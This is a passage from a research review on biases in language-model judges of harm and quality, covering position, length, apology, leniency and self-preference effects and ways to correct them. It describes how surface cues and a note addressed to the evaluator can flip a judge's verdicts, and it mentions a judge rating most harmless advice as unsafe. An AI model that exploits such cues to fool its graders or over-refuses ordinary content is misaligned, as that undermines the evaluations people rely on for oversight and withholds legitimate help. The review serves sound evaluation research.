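Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 features, merged those that were closely related, and tested six judges, including GPT-4.1. On Chatbot Arena, all six favoured bold text more than people did, and people favoured length and creative or engaging writing more than the judges did. People also favoured length more in a second dataset, where raters graded single answers against detailed rubrics.

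This need not contradict the finding that people dislike length, since people can reasonably dislike padding and still prefer fuller answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues added words while trying to keep everything else the same, whereas a naturally longer answer often contains more information. The Bridge estimates are associations in existing data, so they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of added information.

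The six judges differed from people in similar ways, which Maia Polo and colleagues attribute to similar training. A nonzero g is evidence that a judge didn't simply copy a human bias, but it doesn't show whether the judge enlarged that bias or the difference came from another source. The method also can't detect a bias that people and judges share equally, because g would then be zero.

### Leniency

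Managers tend to avoid giving employees the lowest ratings. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) found that GPT-5-mini does the same when it has no clear standard to apply. It rated the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies on a five-point scale, and 61% got the middle rating while almost none got either of the bottom two. Even when the prompt defined the lowest rating as the worst 20% of the group, the model gave it to only 0.2%.

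Model ratings closely resemble human ratings, but the causes may differ. In another test, people and GPT-5-mini estimated how well workers had performed a typing task, using the results from one of ten pages. People's ratings were about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus. The bonus did not affect GPT-5-mini's ratings, which were close to the best possible estimates from the information available. When the model had to sort these workers into fifths, it also used the bottom rating about as often as it should have.

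Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to be lenient from human text, because people rarely condemn business leaders outright in writing, but they didn't test this explanation. If they're right, the bias has a human origin but didn't necessarily come from the raters who produced the model's preference data. Not all judges of harm are lenient, since Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study as unsafe.

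### The missing comparison for harm

No study seems to have repeated Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison with trained raters judging harm or ethical quality. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's trained annotators saw only the original answers, and Eiras and colleagues' raters labelled one reply at a time, so a slight preference for one version of an answer would not have shown up in either study.

A study of which biases a judge picks up from human raters would need both trained raters and ordinary crowdworkers. A rater trained on a rubric to ignore disclaimers might call two harmful replies a tie, while an untrained rater might give one of them some credit for apologizing. If the judge learned from untrained raters, comparing it only with trained ones could make a bias it copied seem to come from somewhere else.

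Both groups and the judge should answer the same question, such as "which response is safer?", about the same pairs. If neither group favours the apology but the judge does, the preference probably didn't come from people like them. The researchers would then need to check whether apologies were more common among the approved answers in the judge's training data, which is possible for open reward models but usually not for commercial judges.

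## Whether larger and reasoning judges are less swayed

A team whose judge is swayed by surface cues such as apologies might switch to a larger model, or to one that reasons before it answers. These are separate choices, because small models can reason too and some models can answer with or without reasoning. Larger judges of harm usually agree more with people, but they aren't consistently less sensitive to surface cues. Reasoning often makes a judge more accurate, and it seems to reduce sensitivity to these cues most when the judge can work out the right answer itself.

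### Size in harm ratings

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested larger and smaller models from five families, all from late 2023 to mid-2024. Each cell below gives the larger model's figure, then the smaller one's. The last three columns ignore the direction of the effect, so a lower number is better.

| Family | Agreement with people (%) | Apology: win-rate shift (points) | Order: win-rate shift (points) | Order, identical answers: net win rate (%) |
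|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B, 8B) | 71, 66 | 6, 12 | 18, 4 | 9, 64 |
| Claude 3 (Sonnet, Haiku) | 70, 66 | 4, 10 | 16, 29 | 1, 11 |
| Mistral (Large, 8x7b) | 68, 65 | 1, 5 | 12, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Command R (Plus, R) | 62, 62 | 1, 8 | 13, 0 | 0, 36 |
| GPT-4 (4o, 4o mini) | 68, 69 | 13, 12 | 15, 23 | 0, 1 |

The larger model agreed more with people in three families. When judges compared answers from different models, apologies swayed the larger judge less in four families, but the order of the answers swayed it more in three.

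The order of the two answers had little effect on the larger judges when the answers were identical, probably because these judges detected the match and called a tie. That ability doesn't reduce the effect of order when the answers differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that small models may be more sensitive to apologies because developers train them on larger models' output, but they didn't test this explanation.

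Models in the same family can also differ in their training, and some of these judges' sizes are unpublished. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to whether the more expensive model is worth buying, but weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Size in ratings of general quality

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of how well answers follow instructions, and the stronger judges appeared less biased. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 12% to 15% for MiniMax's models. The measured bias from harmless padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13.

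Across the eight judges, accuracy and sensitivity to order had a correlation of −0.957. Some of that correlation may be arithmetic, because a judge that reverses its verdict when the answers swap places is right in only one of the two orders. A judge that does this on 32% of pairs can't average more than 84% accuracy across the two orders.

Self-preference can grow with model size. With their matched-failure control, Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 judges' excess preference for their own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions rose steadily, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. The trend was less regular on code, where the excess was 6.9 points for the 14B model and only 0.5 for the 32B model.

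Training can matter more than size. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tests two reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both about 83% accurate on unaltered answers. Surface cues and similar distractions flipped 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's. The study attributes the difference to the second model's larger and better-filtered preference data.

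### The same model with thinking on and off

The cleanest test of reasoning compares the same model with and without it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with small Qwen 3 models, which can write out their reasoning before the verdict or skip it. They tested the 4B model on 1,000 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs that includes a safety category.

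For every type of cue, thinking raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same. With padding, for example, it rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. But the benefit varied a lot by task. The averages below cover five cues: answer order, a claimed majority, a named author, a demographic label and an irrelevant remark.

| Task | Average gain in consistency from thinking (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 13.0 |
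| Difficult chat | 4.8 |
| Safety | 2.1 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.2 |

Thinking made the judge only slightly more consistent on safety, partly because it was already 89% to 95% consistent without thinking. Some of the gain may come from fewer random changes in its judgments. None of the five cues was a feature of the reply's own wording, and the padding test didn't include safety, so the results don't show whether thinking would stop an apology from improving a harmful reply's rating.

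A detailed rubric improved accuracy on safety more than thinking did. The 4B model chose the right answer 84.2% of the time with neither, 87.7% with thinking, and 95.3% with a rubric that described a good refusal and penalised needless ones. The 1.7B model gained 13 points from the rubric but nothing from thinking. The 0.6B model stayed below 50% with either, so a judge can be too small for either method to work.

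### Reasoning models compared with other judges

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* concludes that strong reasoning reduces bias. Across its twelve cues, the flip rates of its three reasoning models were 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't reason first, had a similar rate of 12.4%. The answers came from a general preference dataset, so the study didn't test harm or ethics specifically.

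The evidence that reasoning makes judges less easily swayed looks weaker when the cues are considered separately. Nine of the cues, including length, confident wording, flattery and emotional tone, are in the answers themselves. The first column below shows the average of the published rates for those nine, weighted by the number of test cases.

| Judge | Nine cues in the answers (%) | Answer order (%) | Claimed majority (%) | Imitation of reflection (%) |
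|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.5 | 9.6 | 19.5 | 11.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 9.1 | 25.4 | 22.6 | 8.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 11.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 11.4 |
| o4-mini | 14.1 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.6 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 33.7 |

Kimi and a small reward model were less sensitive to cues in the answers than two of the three reasoning models. Reasoning models did better mainly on answer order and claimed majorities, which don't change the answers. The first column is more relevant to someone worried about apologies or warm wording.

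These flip rates can also miss some biases. For most cues in the answers, the researchers added the cue to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, so the rates don't show when a judge penalizes the cue. The order test moves the better answer from first place to second, so it detects only a preference for the first answer.

In the study's other comparison of judge types, models specialised for evaluation weren't necessarily harder to sway than general chat models. Four older models that developers had fine-tuned to write evaluations had flip rates from 23.9% to 42.4%, while the strongest general chat models had rates close to 10%. Reward models ranged from 11.4% to 26.6% on the nine cues that applied to them.

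### Phrases that imitate reflection

Reasoning could also create a new weakness. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two unchanged answers, and DeepSeek judges chose the later answer more often. The researchers call this superficial reflection bias and suggest that reasoning models treat the earlier answer as a draft because they learn from text in which a long deliberation leads to a final answer.

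DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, showed a similar pattern, so this weakness isn't limited to reasoning models. Without the inserted phrase, V3 also favored the later answer more strongly than DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model. Across four sets of human preferences, V3 picked the better answer 89% of the time when it came second and about 55% when it came first, compared with 81% and 70% for R1.

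The flip rates in the table above don't suggest that reasoning models have a special weakness either. The same phrase affected Kimi about as much as it affected them, and it affected Qwen2.5-7B far more. Both studies put the phrase between the answers, where it wouldn't normally appear. A more realistic test for harm would put it inside a reply, such as before a dangerous instruction that the writer seems to have reconsidered.

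Wang and colleagues also tested how judges respond to claims that a majority favours a wrong answer, and to false appeals to authority that support one. The table shows the average accuracy each judge lost across four datasets. R1-70b is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Judge | Reasons first | Claimed majority, preference data (points lost) | False authority, factual questions (points lost) |
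|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| R1-70b | yes | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | no | 7.3 | 6.5 |

In both matched pairs, the reasoning model lost less accuracy to majority opinion than the non-reasoning model, although Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models as more vulnerable to it. With false authority, the reasoning model lost less accuracy in the DeepSeek pair but more in the Llama pair. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost the least in both tests.

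Small differences in these results mean little, because DeepSeek-R1 was 76% accurate on the unaltered chemistry questions in one test and 91% in the other. None of the datasets was about harm or ethics.

### Asking an ordinary model to reason

A team can also tell an ordinary chat model to think step by step. Roytburg and colleagues tried this with five Llama and Qwen judges from 2024 on maths, code and multiple-choice questions. They describe the benefit as inconsistent and conclude that the evidence for it is limited.

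Their figures are a little more encouraging. After the control for difficult questions, judges' excess preference for their own wrong answers was lower with step-by-step reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 23.3 points to 9.7 on multiple-choice questions. But in maths, it rose from 9.4 to 18.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. The two sets of results cover different numbers of failed answers, so the comparison is rough.

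A judge that gets a maths problem wrong may repeat the mistake when it reasons about the answers, and then be more likely to favour its earlier answer. That would explain the rise, although the study doesn't test it.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues changed only the reasoning mode of one model. DeepSeek-R1 and V3 also differ in training, so their results could differ even if R1 skipped its reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues used a prompt to elicit reasoning from models with no special training in it, so a poor result there is weak evidence about models built to reason.

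The task probably matters more than the judge's size or whether it reasons. A judge that can work out that 17 × 6 is 102 has less need to rely on a claim about what most people think. Some questions about harm can also be checked, such as whether a reply that opens with an apology still contains ten tweets about chemtrails. A judge has no comparable way to check whether it was wrong to read a daughter's diary. Reasoning might therefore help a judge more in spotting a false refusal than in ignoring a warm tone in a moral argument.

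Reasoning seems to help judges more with answer order and claimed majorities than with an answer's wording. No published experiment seems to have compared the same judge with and without reasoning on harmful replies with added apologies or disclaimers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that reasoning might help, but their prompt told judges not to explain their answers.

### Judges from late 2026

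Most of these results come from models that are one or more generations old. Lukassen and colleagues found that their five judges from 2026 hardly ever changed a verdict when the answers swapped places, so position bias may be decreasing in the best models. This does not show that those models are also less swayed by other cues, such as emotional tone or invented citations.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, which has pairs of right and wrong answers, but only from 87.8% to 89.6% on LLMBar. The small Qwen3.5-4B improved from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench with reasoning, about level with GPT-5.6 without it. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-4B took about two minutes per verdict on a laptop.

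Subramanian also added a note to the wrong answer, addressed directly to the evaluator. This is closer to an attack than a surface cue. The note reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts without reasoning and 1.1% with it. Accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. Two typed decision models were almost equally accurate on LLMBar (88.3% and 88.5%), but the note reversed none of one model's correct verdicts and 49% of the other's.

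### What to measure when choosing a judge

A judge's leaderboard rank is a poor substitute for testing it on the intended task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges from nine providers and found that a judge's rank could change by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Two judges already in commercial use gave very consistent verdicts on repeated text but had a clear position bias. The study recommends using at least two different kinds of benchmark, correcting agreement for chance, and measuring consistency and bias together. It also recommends less emphasis on length bias, which was tiny in its tests. That seems premature for harm ratings, because the effect of length varies widely between other studies.

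Leniency needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that changing the judge model could shift leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points in a classification task, while accuracy seldom changed much. Two judges could therefore be equally accurate on a labelled dataset but give very different estimates of the rate of harm.

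The team should test the exact model, prompt and reasoning setting it plans to use, with the cues that occur in its own texts. It can then combine the results. If a judge catches a share c of plain harmful replies, a cue flips a share f of those correct verdicts to safe, and a share s of harmful replies contain the cue, then

share of harmful replies caught = c × (1 − f × s).

This assumes that the cue never helps the judge catch a reply it would otherwise miss, and that replies with the cue are otherwise as easy to judge as the rest.

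Suppose a large reasoning judge catches 90% of harmful replies that contain no apology, but adding an apology flips 12% of those verdicts. Suppose a smaller judge catches 86%, and adding an apology flips 3%. The large judge catches more harmful replies overall as long as fewer than about half of them contain an apology.

The smaller judge may still be better for comparing two models. If one model always apologises, the other never does, and their replies are equally harmful, the large judge will catch 79% of the first model's harmful replies and 90% of the second's. The smaller judge will catch 83% and 86%, so it gives the apologetic model a much smaller unearned advantage.

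## Reducing a judge's sensitivity and measuring what remains

A team can sometimes reduce a judge's sensitivity to a cue without replacing the judge. It can change the prompt, combine several verdicts, adjust the results or retrain the judge, listed roughly from least to most effort. It should repeat the paired test after each change, because a correction can raise the judge's agreement with people without reducing its biases.

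### Instructions to grade content only

The easiest correction is a clearer instruction. Zhou and colleagues tried two grading prompts on GPT-4o-mini in their test of added passages. Under the general prompt, the most effective passage changed 58 of 291 correct verdicts (19.9%). Under a shorter prompt that told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content, the same passage changed 1.7%.

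The general prompt already contained a warning and described this kind of disguised reply as unsafe. The two prompts differ in several ways, so it is hard to say what made the shorter one work. The remaining 1.7% comes from only five replies, so the true rate could be from under 1% to about 4%.

The shorter prompt also cut the effect of disclaimers and moral reflections in harmful replies to 0.3% or less. It may have made the judge slightly worse on refusals. With it, a closing lecture about danger changed 2.3% of correct verdicts on refusals, compared with 0.4% under the general prompt, though the difference could be due to chance.

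A prompt can also name the cue and warn the judge about it. Yin and colleagues tested such warnings on questions with definite answers, mostly factual ones. They also tried self-critique, in which the judge checks its first verdict for bias and decides again, which takes extra calls. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the judge chose the right answer when the wrong one had the cue.

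| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6: standard | Warning | Self-critique | Gemma 4 26B: standard | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Emotional tone | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

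Warnings helped most with invented citations and hardly at all with length or formatting, where self-critique did better. With citations, a warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes and self-critique corrected 28. Self-critique also worked when the prompt didn't name the cue, but less well in some cases. For example, asking Claude to look for "any systematic bias" raised its accuracy on the length test only to 94.8%.

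These gains may overstate the improvement. The wrong answer always had the cue, so a judge that had started to penalise citations would score just as well as one that had learned to ignore them.

### When a judge doesn't follow its instructions

Instructions work less well when they conflict with what a judge learned in training. In a June 2026 study, Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of safety, for instance by making any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On one set of multilingual prompts, their 13 judges changed about 5% of verdicts on average, though the new definitions required changing more than 15%. Leaving out the original definition altered accuracy by no more than 0.02, so the judges had apparently been relying on their own standards.

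When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same texts into categories A and B, the judges followed the new definitions more than twice as often. They still changed fewer verdicts than the definitions required, but they could apply the definitions better than their safety verdicts suggested.

A team that writes its own definition of harm therefore can't assume that the judge applies it. The team should test the judge on texts where its definition and the usual one disagree, because on other texts a judge that ignores the team's definition can give the same verdicts as one that follows it. An instruction to ignore disclaimers may be easier to follow, since it doesn't change which content counts as safe, and Zhou and colleagues' result suggests that at least one judge can follow it.

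Narrower questions may also help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether a reply contains a particular kind of harmful material rather than whether it is safe. For the chemtrail tweets, the question could be "Does the reply contain tweets claiming that chemtrails are real?" The apology is unlikely to change the answer to that question.

### Rubrics, order swapping and reasoning

Soumik compared nine set-ups, including a baseline with a minimal prompt, on judgments of general answer quality. The main corrections were giving the judge a rubric with five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity; having it reason step by step before its verdict; and having it judge each pair in both orders, with a tie if the verdicts disagreed. A combined method used all three.

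The first two columns of figures below show agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. The other three show the net win rate of longer answers in the padding test, where the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Agreement: baseline (%) | Agreement: combined (%) | Longer answer: baseline (%) | Longer answer: reasoning (%) | Longer answer: combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | −12 | 6 | 14 |
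| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 24 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 44 | 46 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | −4 | 26 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 40 | 40 | 32 |

The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points, the largest gain on MT-Bench. But it also made Claude favour longer answers and increased its net preference for markdown from 68% to 73%. Four of the five judges favoured longer answers more under the combined method than at baseline, which measuring agreement alone would not have revealed.

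Some of the gain in agreement may come from more frequent ties. People called a tie in 97 of the 400 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 17 at baseline and 65 with the combined method. More frequent ties can't explain Claude's gain, because its ties fell from 98 to 50.

The rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, the rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. The safety rubric that Jayarao and colleagues gave a small Qwen judge helped much more, probably because it described a good refusal instead of listing general virtues.

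**Swapping the order** of the answers removes verdicts that depend on position, but not a bias toward something in the answer itself, such as an apology. GPT-4 Turbo's strong preference for apologies remained after averaging over both orders. Swapping raised agreement by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench but lowered it by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where a tie always counts as wrong. That drop overstates the harm, because some of the verdicts lost to ties had been right in only one order.

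**Reasoning** needs only one call, though a longer one. It raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and reduced its net preference for markdown from 68% to 49%. But it made four of the judges favour longer answers more. Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may make the longer answer seem more thorough.

### Juries

A jury can reduce the effect of biases that its members don't share. Suppose a cue flips 15% of each judge's correct verdicts. If three judges make these mistakes independently, at least two will be wrong on about 6% of replies, so a majority vote removes more than half of the effect. The vote doesn't help when all three make mistakes on the same replies.

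Asking one judge three times is close to the second case. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini under the general prompt, the flip rate for the most effective passage fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three juries on their safety comparisons: one with the larger model from each of five families, one with the smaller models, and one with three judges. They chose Command R Plus for the three-judge jury because it was hard to sway, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because they agreed well with people and had opposite position biases. This jury was the most robust, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. All three juries agreed with people about as well as the best single judges or better.

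The individual results suggest why. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both favoured apologies, so together they could outvote Command R Plus. Position bias was only partly balanced, because Llama and Command R Plus both favoured the first answer and only Claude favoured the second. A team choosing a jury therefore needs to check which way each cue biases each model, and whether a majority share that bias.

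Maia Polo and colleagues found that six language models judging general quality differed from people in similar ways, so adding judges with similar training to a jury may not help much. A jury of three equally priced judges also costs at least three times as much as a single one.

### Adjusting the results statistically

A team can also leave the verdicts alone and estimate how much a cue contributed to them. The simplest version extends the Bradley-Terry model. If p is the probability that model A's answer beats model B's, then

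ln(p / (1 − p)) = (θ_A − θ_B) + φd.

Here θ_A and θ_B measure how good the judge considers each model apart from the cue, d is the difference between the two answers in the cue, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for it. For length, d could be the difference in word count divided by its standard deviation. For an apology, it would be 1 if only A's answer has one, −1 if only B's does, and 0 otherwise. After estimating θ and φ from many verdicts, the team sets d to zero:

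adjusted win rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Suppose θ_A − θ_B is 0.2, φ is 0.5, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Then A wins about 67% of comparisons before the adjustment and 55% after. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for the AlpacaEval benchmark in 2024, and Soumik lists them among the corrections a team can apply after judging.

The method fails if A always apologises and B never does, which may be when a team most wants to use it. In that case d is 1 in every pair, so more data can't separate the effect of apologies from the difference between the models. The team would have to add or remove apologies in some of the answers and have them judged again.

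It should then estimate φ from contests between the two models, not from pairs of nearly identical answers. GPT-4 Turbo's net win rate of 97% for apologies on such pairs would give a φ of about 4.2, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 98%. In contests between models, apologies shifted its win rates by only 15 points, so this estimate would overcorrect badly.

The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. If one model's safety advice is longer because it includes a warning the patient needs, φ may capture some of that warning's value. The method also corrects only the comparison between models, not individual verdicts, so it won't help a team that uses the judge to block harmful replies.

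### Retraining on pairs that break the link

Retraining is meant to remove the preference itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers from a reward model's training data where neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and the team trained the reward model to keep preferring the original chosen answer. They mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so the new data wouldn't differ too much from the old.

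Across five features, the average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the model's skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed. The results for individual features were much less even:

- Vagueness: miscalibration fell by 22.8 points.
- Jargon: it fell by 17.1 points.
- Length: it fell by 3.4 points.
- Flattery: it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.
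- Structure: it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

The two increases are overcorrections. The original reward models already favored structured answers about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less, so training against those features moved the models further from human preferences. In the new pairs, the worse answer always has the feature, which could teach a model to penalize lists instead of ignoring them. A more balanced set would also include pairs where the better answer has the list.

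*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (March 2026) describes a way to train judges to resist twelve biases. GPT-4o writes extra rejected answers that contain errors but have a conspicuous cue, such as an authoritative tone. The researchers train a prompted judge first on a few worked examples with reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. They train a reward model to score the good answer above both the ordinary rejected answer and the new ones.

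Training with the extra answers reduced the flip rate of Qwen2.5-7B, used as a prompted judge, from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without them reduced it to 20.7%, so the extra answers account for about 10 points of the 16-point improvement. In a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, adding the extra answers reduced the flip rate from 30.4% to 12.2%.

Training with the extra answers reduced the judge's general ability. Compared with the same training without them, the prompted judge's agreement with the correct labels fell from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench, and by 0.7 to 2.5 points on three other benchmarks. When the researchers used as many biased pairs as ordinary ones, agreement on one of those benchmarks dropped from 61.6% to 53.2%.

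The judge may also have learned to penalise the cues. It was 72.1% accurate on unaltered answers but 77.4% accurate after the researchers added the cues, mostly to the worse answers. A judge that ignored the cues should have scored about the same in both cases. Both trained reward models showed the same pattern.

It is also unclear how well such training protects against new cues, because the training and the test covered the same twelve biases. Yin and colleagues tried a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect four biases in a judge's verdicts. On three biases outside its training, its feedback made the judge worse in five of nine cases. A team that retrains a judge should therefore leave at least one cue out of the training data and test on it.

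### When a correction goes too far

Telling a judge to ignore a cue can also make it ignore real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied this in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, using citations in answers to factual questions. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time. The researchers then tried increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations.

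The instructions stopped the judges from choosing worse answers because of their citations, and the judges still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time. However, the instructions caused a problem with 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out a step in the reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. As the instructions became stricter, the judges started calling these pairs ties, in some cases well before the strictest version.

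If two harmful replies differ only in that one includes an apology, the judge should call a tie. A tie is wrong if the apologetic reply also leaves out the most dangerous step. A judge that always calls a tie would get a perfect score on a test that uses only pairs differing by an apology.

Zhao and colleagues largely solved the problem by splitting the work into two calls. In the first, a model turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, reasoning, missing support and unsupported claims, without the citations. In the second, the judge compares the records. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. A harm judge could work from a similar record of what each reply enables a reader to do. However, the method depends on the first model leaving out nothing that matters.

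Which cues a judge should ignore depends on the question it is asked. Telling it to ignore tone makes sense when it is looking for bomb-making instructions, but would be a serious mistake when it is looking for harassment, where contempt may be the whole offence. A team that cares about both harms should ask about each separately.

Training a judge to reject vague answers could also make it penalise honest hedges. It might prefer a flat "this is safe" to "this is probably safe, but it depends on your kidney function", even though the qualification is important information for the patient. The training data therefore need examples in which the more cautious answer is better.

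A simple check can show whether a judge has started to penalise a cue. Take pairs in which one answer is better, add the cue to the worse answer, and measure the judge's accuracy. Then add it to the better answer instead:

direction = accuracy with the cue on the worse answer − accuracy with the cue on the better answer.

A result near zero means the cue has little net effect. A negative result means the judge rewards the cue, and a positive result means the judge penalises it. In Lukassen and colleagues' citation test, GPT-6.1 Sol's result was 94 − 27 = 67 points, a strong penalty. A correction that made this judge penalise citations more would have made it worse.

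### Choosing a correction

The figures below come from different judges and tests, so they are not a ranking.

| Method | Bias removed | Bias left |
|---|---|---|
| Content-only instruction | Largest effect in one safety test cut from 19.9% to 1.7% of correct verdicts | 1.7%, with possible new errors on refusals |
| Warning that names the cue | Claude Opus 4.6's errors with invented citations cut from 21.2% to 9.4% | 9.4%, and little change for length or formatting |
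| General rubric | No clear benefit | Probably most of it |
| Swapping the order | Verdicts that depend on position | Preferences for wording, length and format |
| Reasoning first | Claude Sonnet 4's net preference for markdown cut from 68% to 49% | 49%, with a stronger preference for length in four of five judges |
| Self-critique | Gemma 4's errors with longer answers cut from 23.6% to 8.4% | 8.4%, and 34.4% with invented citations |
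| Removing the cue before judging | Preference for answers with citations, without the extra ties | Anything the first model leaves in or wrongly takes out |
| Jury of three | Part of most effects | Apology and order effects |
| Statistical adjustment | Average effect of a measured cue on a comparison | Errors in individual verdicts, and effects of unmeasured cues |
| Retraining on added pairs | Gap between model and human skew cut from 20.5 to 10.0 points | Disagreement with people on 32.5% of pairs |
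| Training against twelve biases | Flip rate cut from 20.7% to 10.8%, compared with the same training without biased examples | 10.8%, with unknown effects on new cues |

For a judge of harm or ethics, a sensible order of work is:

1. Run the paired test with the current prompt, and set aside some pairs for a final check.
2. Rewrite the question so that it names the content that counts as harmful, and say whether tone matters.
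3. Judge pairs in both orders, and count the disagreements.
4. If the effect is still too large, try a different judge, a two-step method or a jury whose members lean in different directions.
5. Retrain only if the judge will grade enough text to justify the cost, or if its scores will train another model.
6. After each change, test the cue on better and worse answers, and include cases where the cue should affect the verdict.
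7. Run the final check on the pairs set aside in step 1, and publish the remaining effect next to the judge's results.

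## What a model learns when a judge of moral argument rewards it

If a judge's bias toward a surface cue remains after correction, it matters more when the judge's scores will be used to train another model. A slight bias changes the result of a single comparison only when the two responses are otherwise close, but over many rounds of training it can change the style of nearly everything the model writes.

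The mathematics of Shapira and colleagues applies to any feature of an answer, not only agreement with the user. If β is again how hard training pushes towards high scores, then for small β

change in the feature's average ≈ β × covariance of the feature with the score.

The covariance comes from the model's answers before training. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score higher.

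Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points to a moral argument's score for each standard deviation that its count of obligation words, such as "must", is above average. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an argument one standard deviation ahead would beat an otherwise equal one only 52.5% of the time, a bias that a test of a few hundred pairs could easily miss. But if the count is normally distributed and unrelated to the rest of the score, training with β at 10 would raise the average count by one standard deviation.

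Training reinforces a feature that correlates with the score, whatever the reason for the correlation. If the judge rewards thorough arguments, and thorough arguments contain "must" more often, the model will learn to use "must" more often even if the word itself has no effect on the score.

### A tournament of moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to write better moral arguments. They used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. They confirmed with a logic solver that, as encoded, each dilemma let a person fulfil either of two duties but not both, which ruled out easy compromises. The model had to argue each dilemma from five ethical frameworks (Kantian, utilitarian, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract),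 for 780 prompts in total.

Training on a prompt worked as follows:

1. The model writes eight arguments.
2. The same model judges all 28 pairs in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties converts the results into a strength for each argument.
4. A length penalty reduces the strength of the longer arguments: score = strength − 0.30 × (length − average length of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight lengths.
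5. Training makes an argument more probable if it scores above the average of the other seven, and less probable if it scores below.

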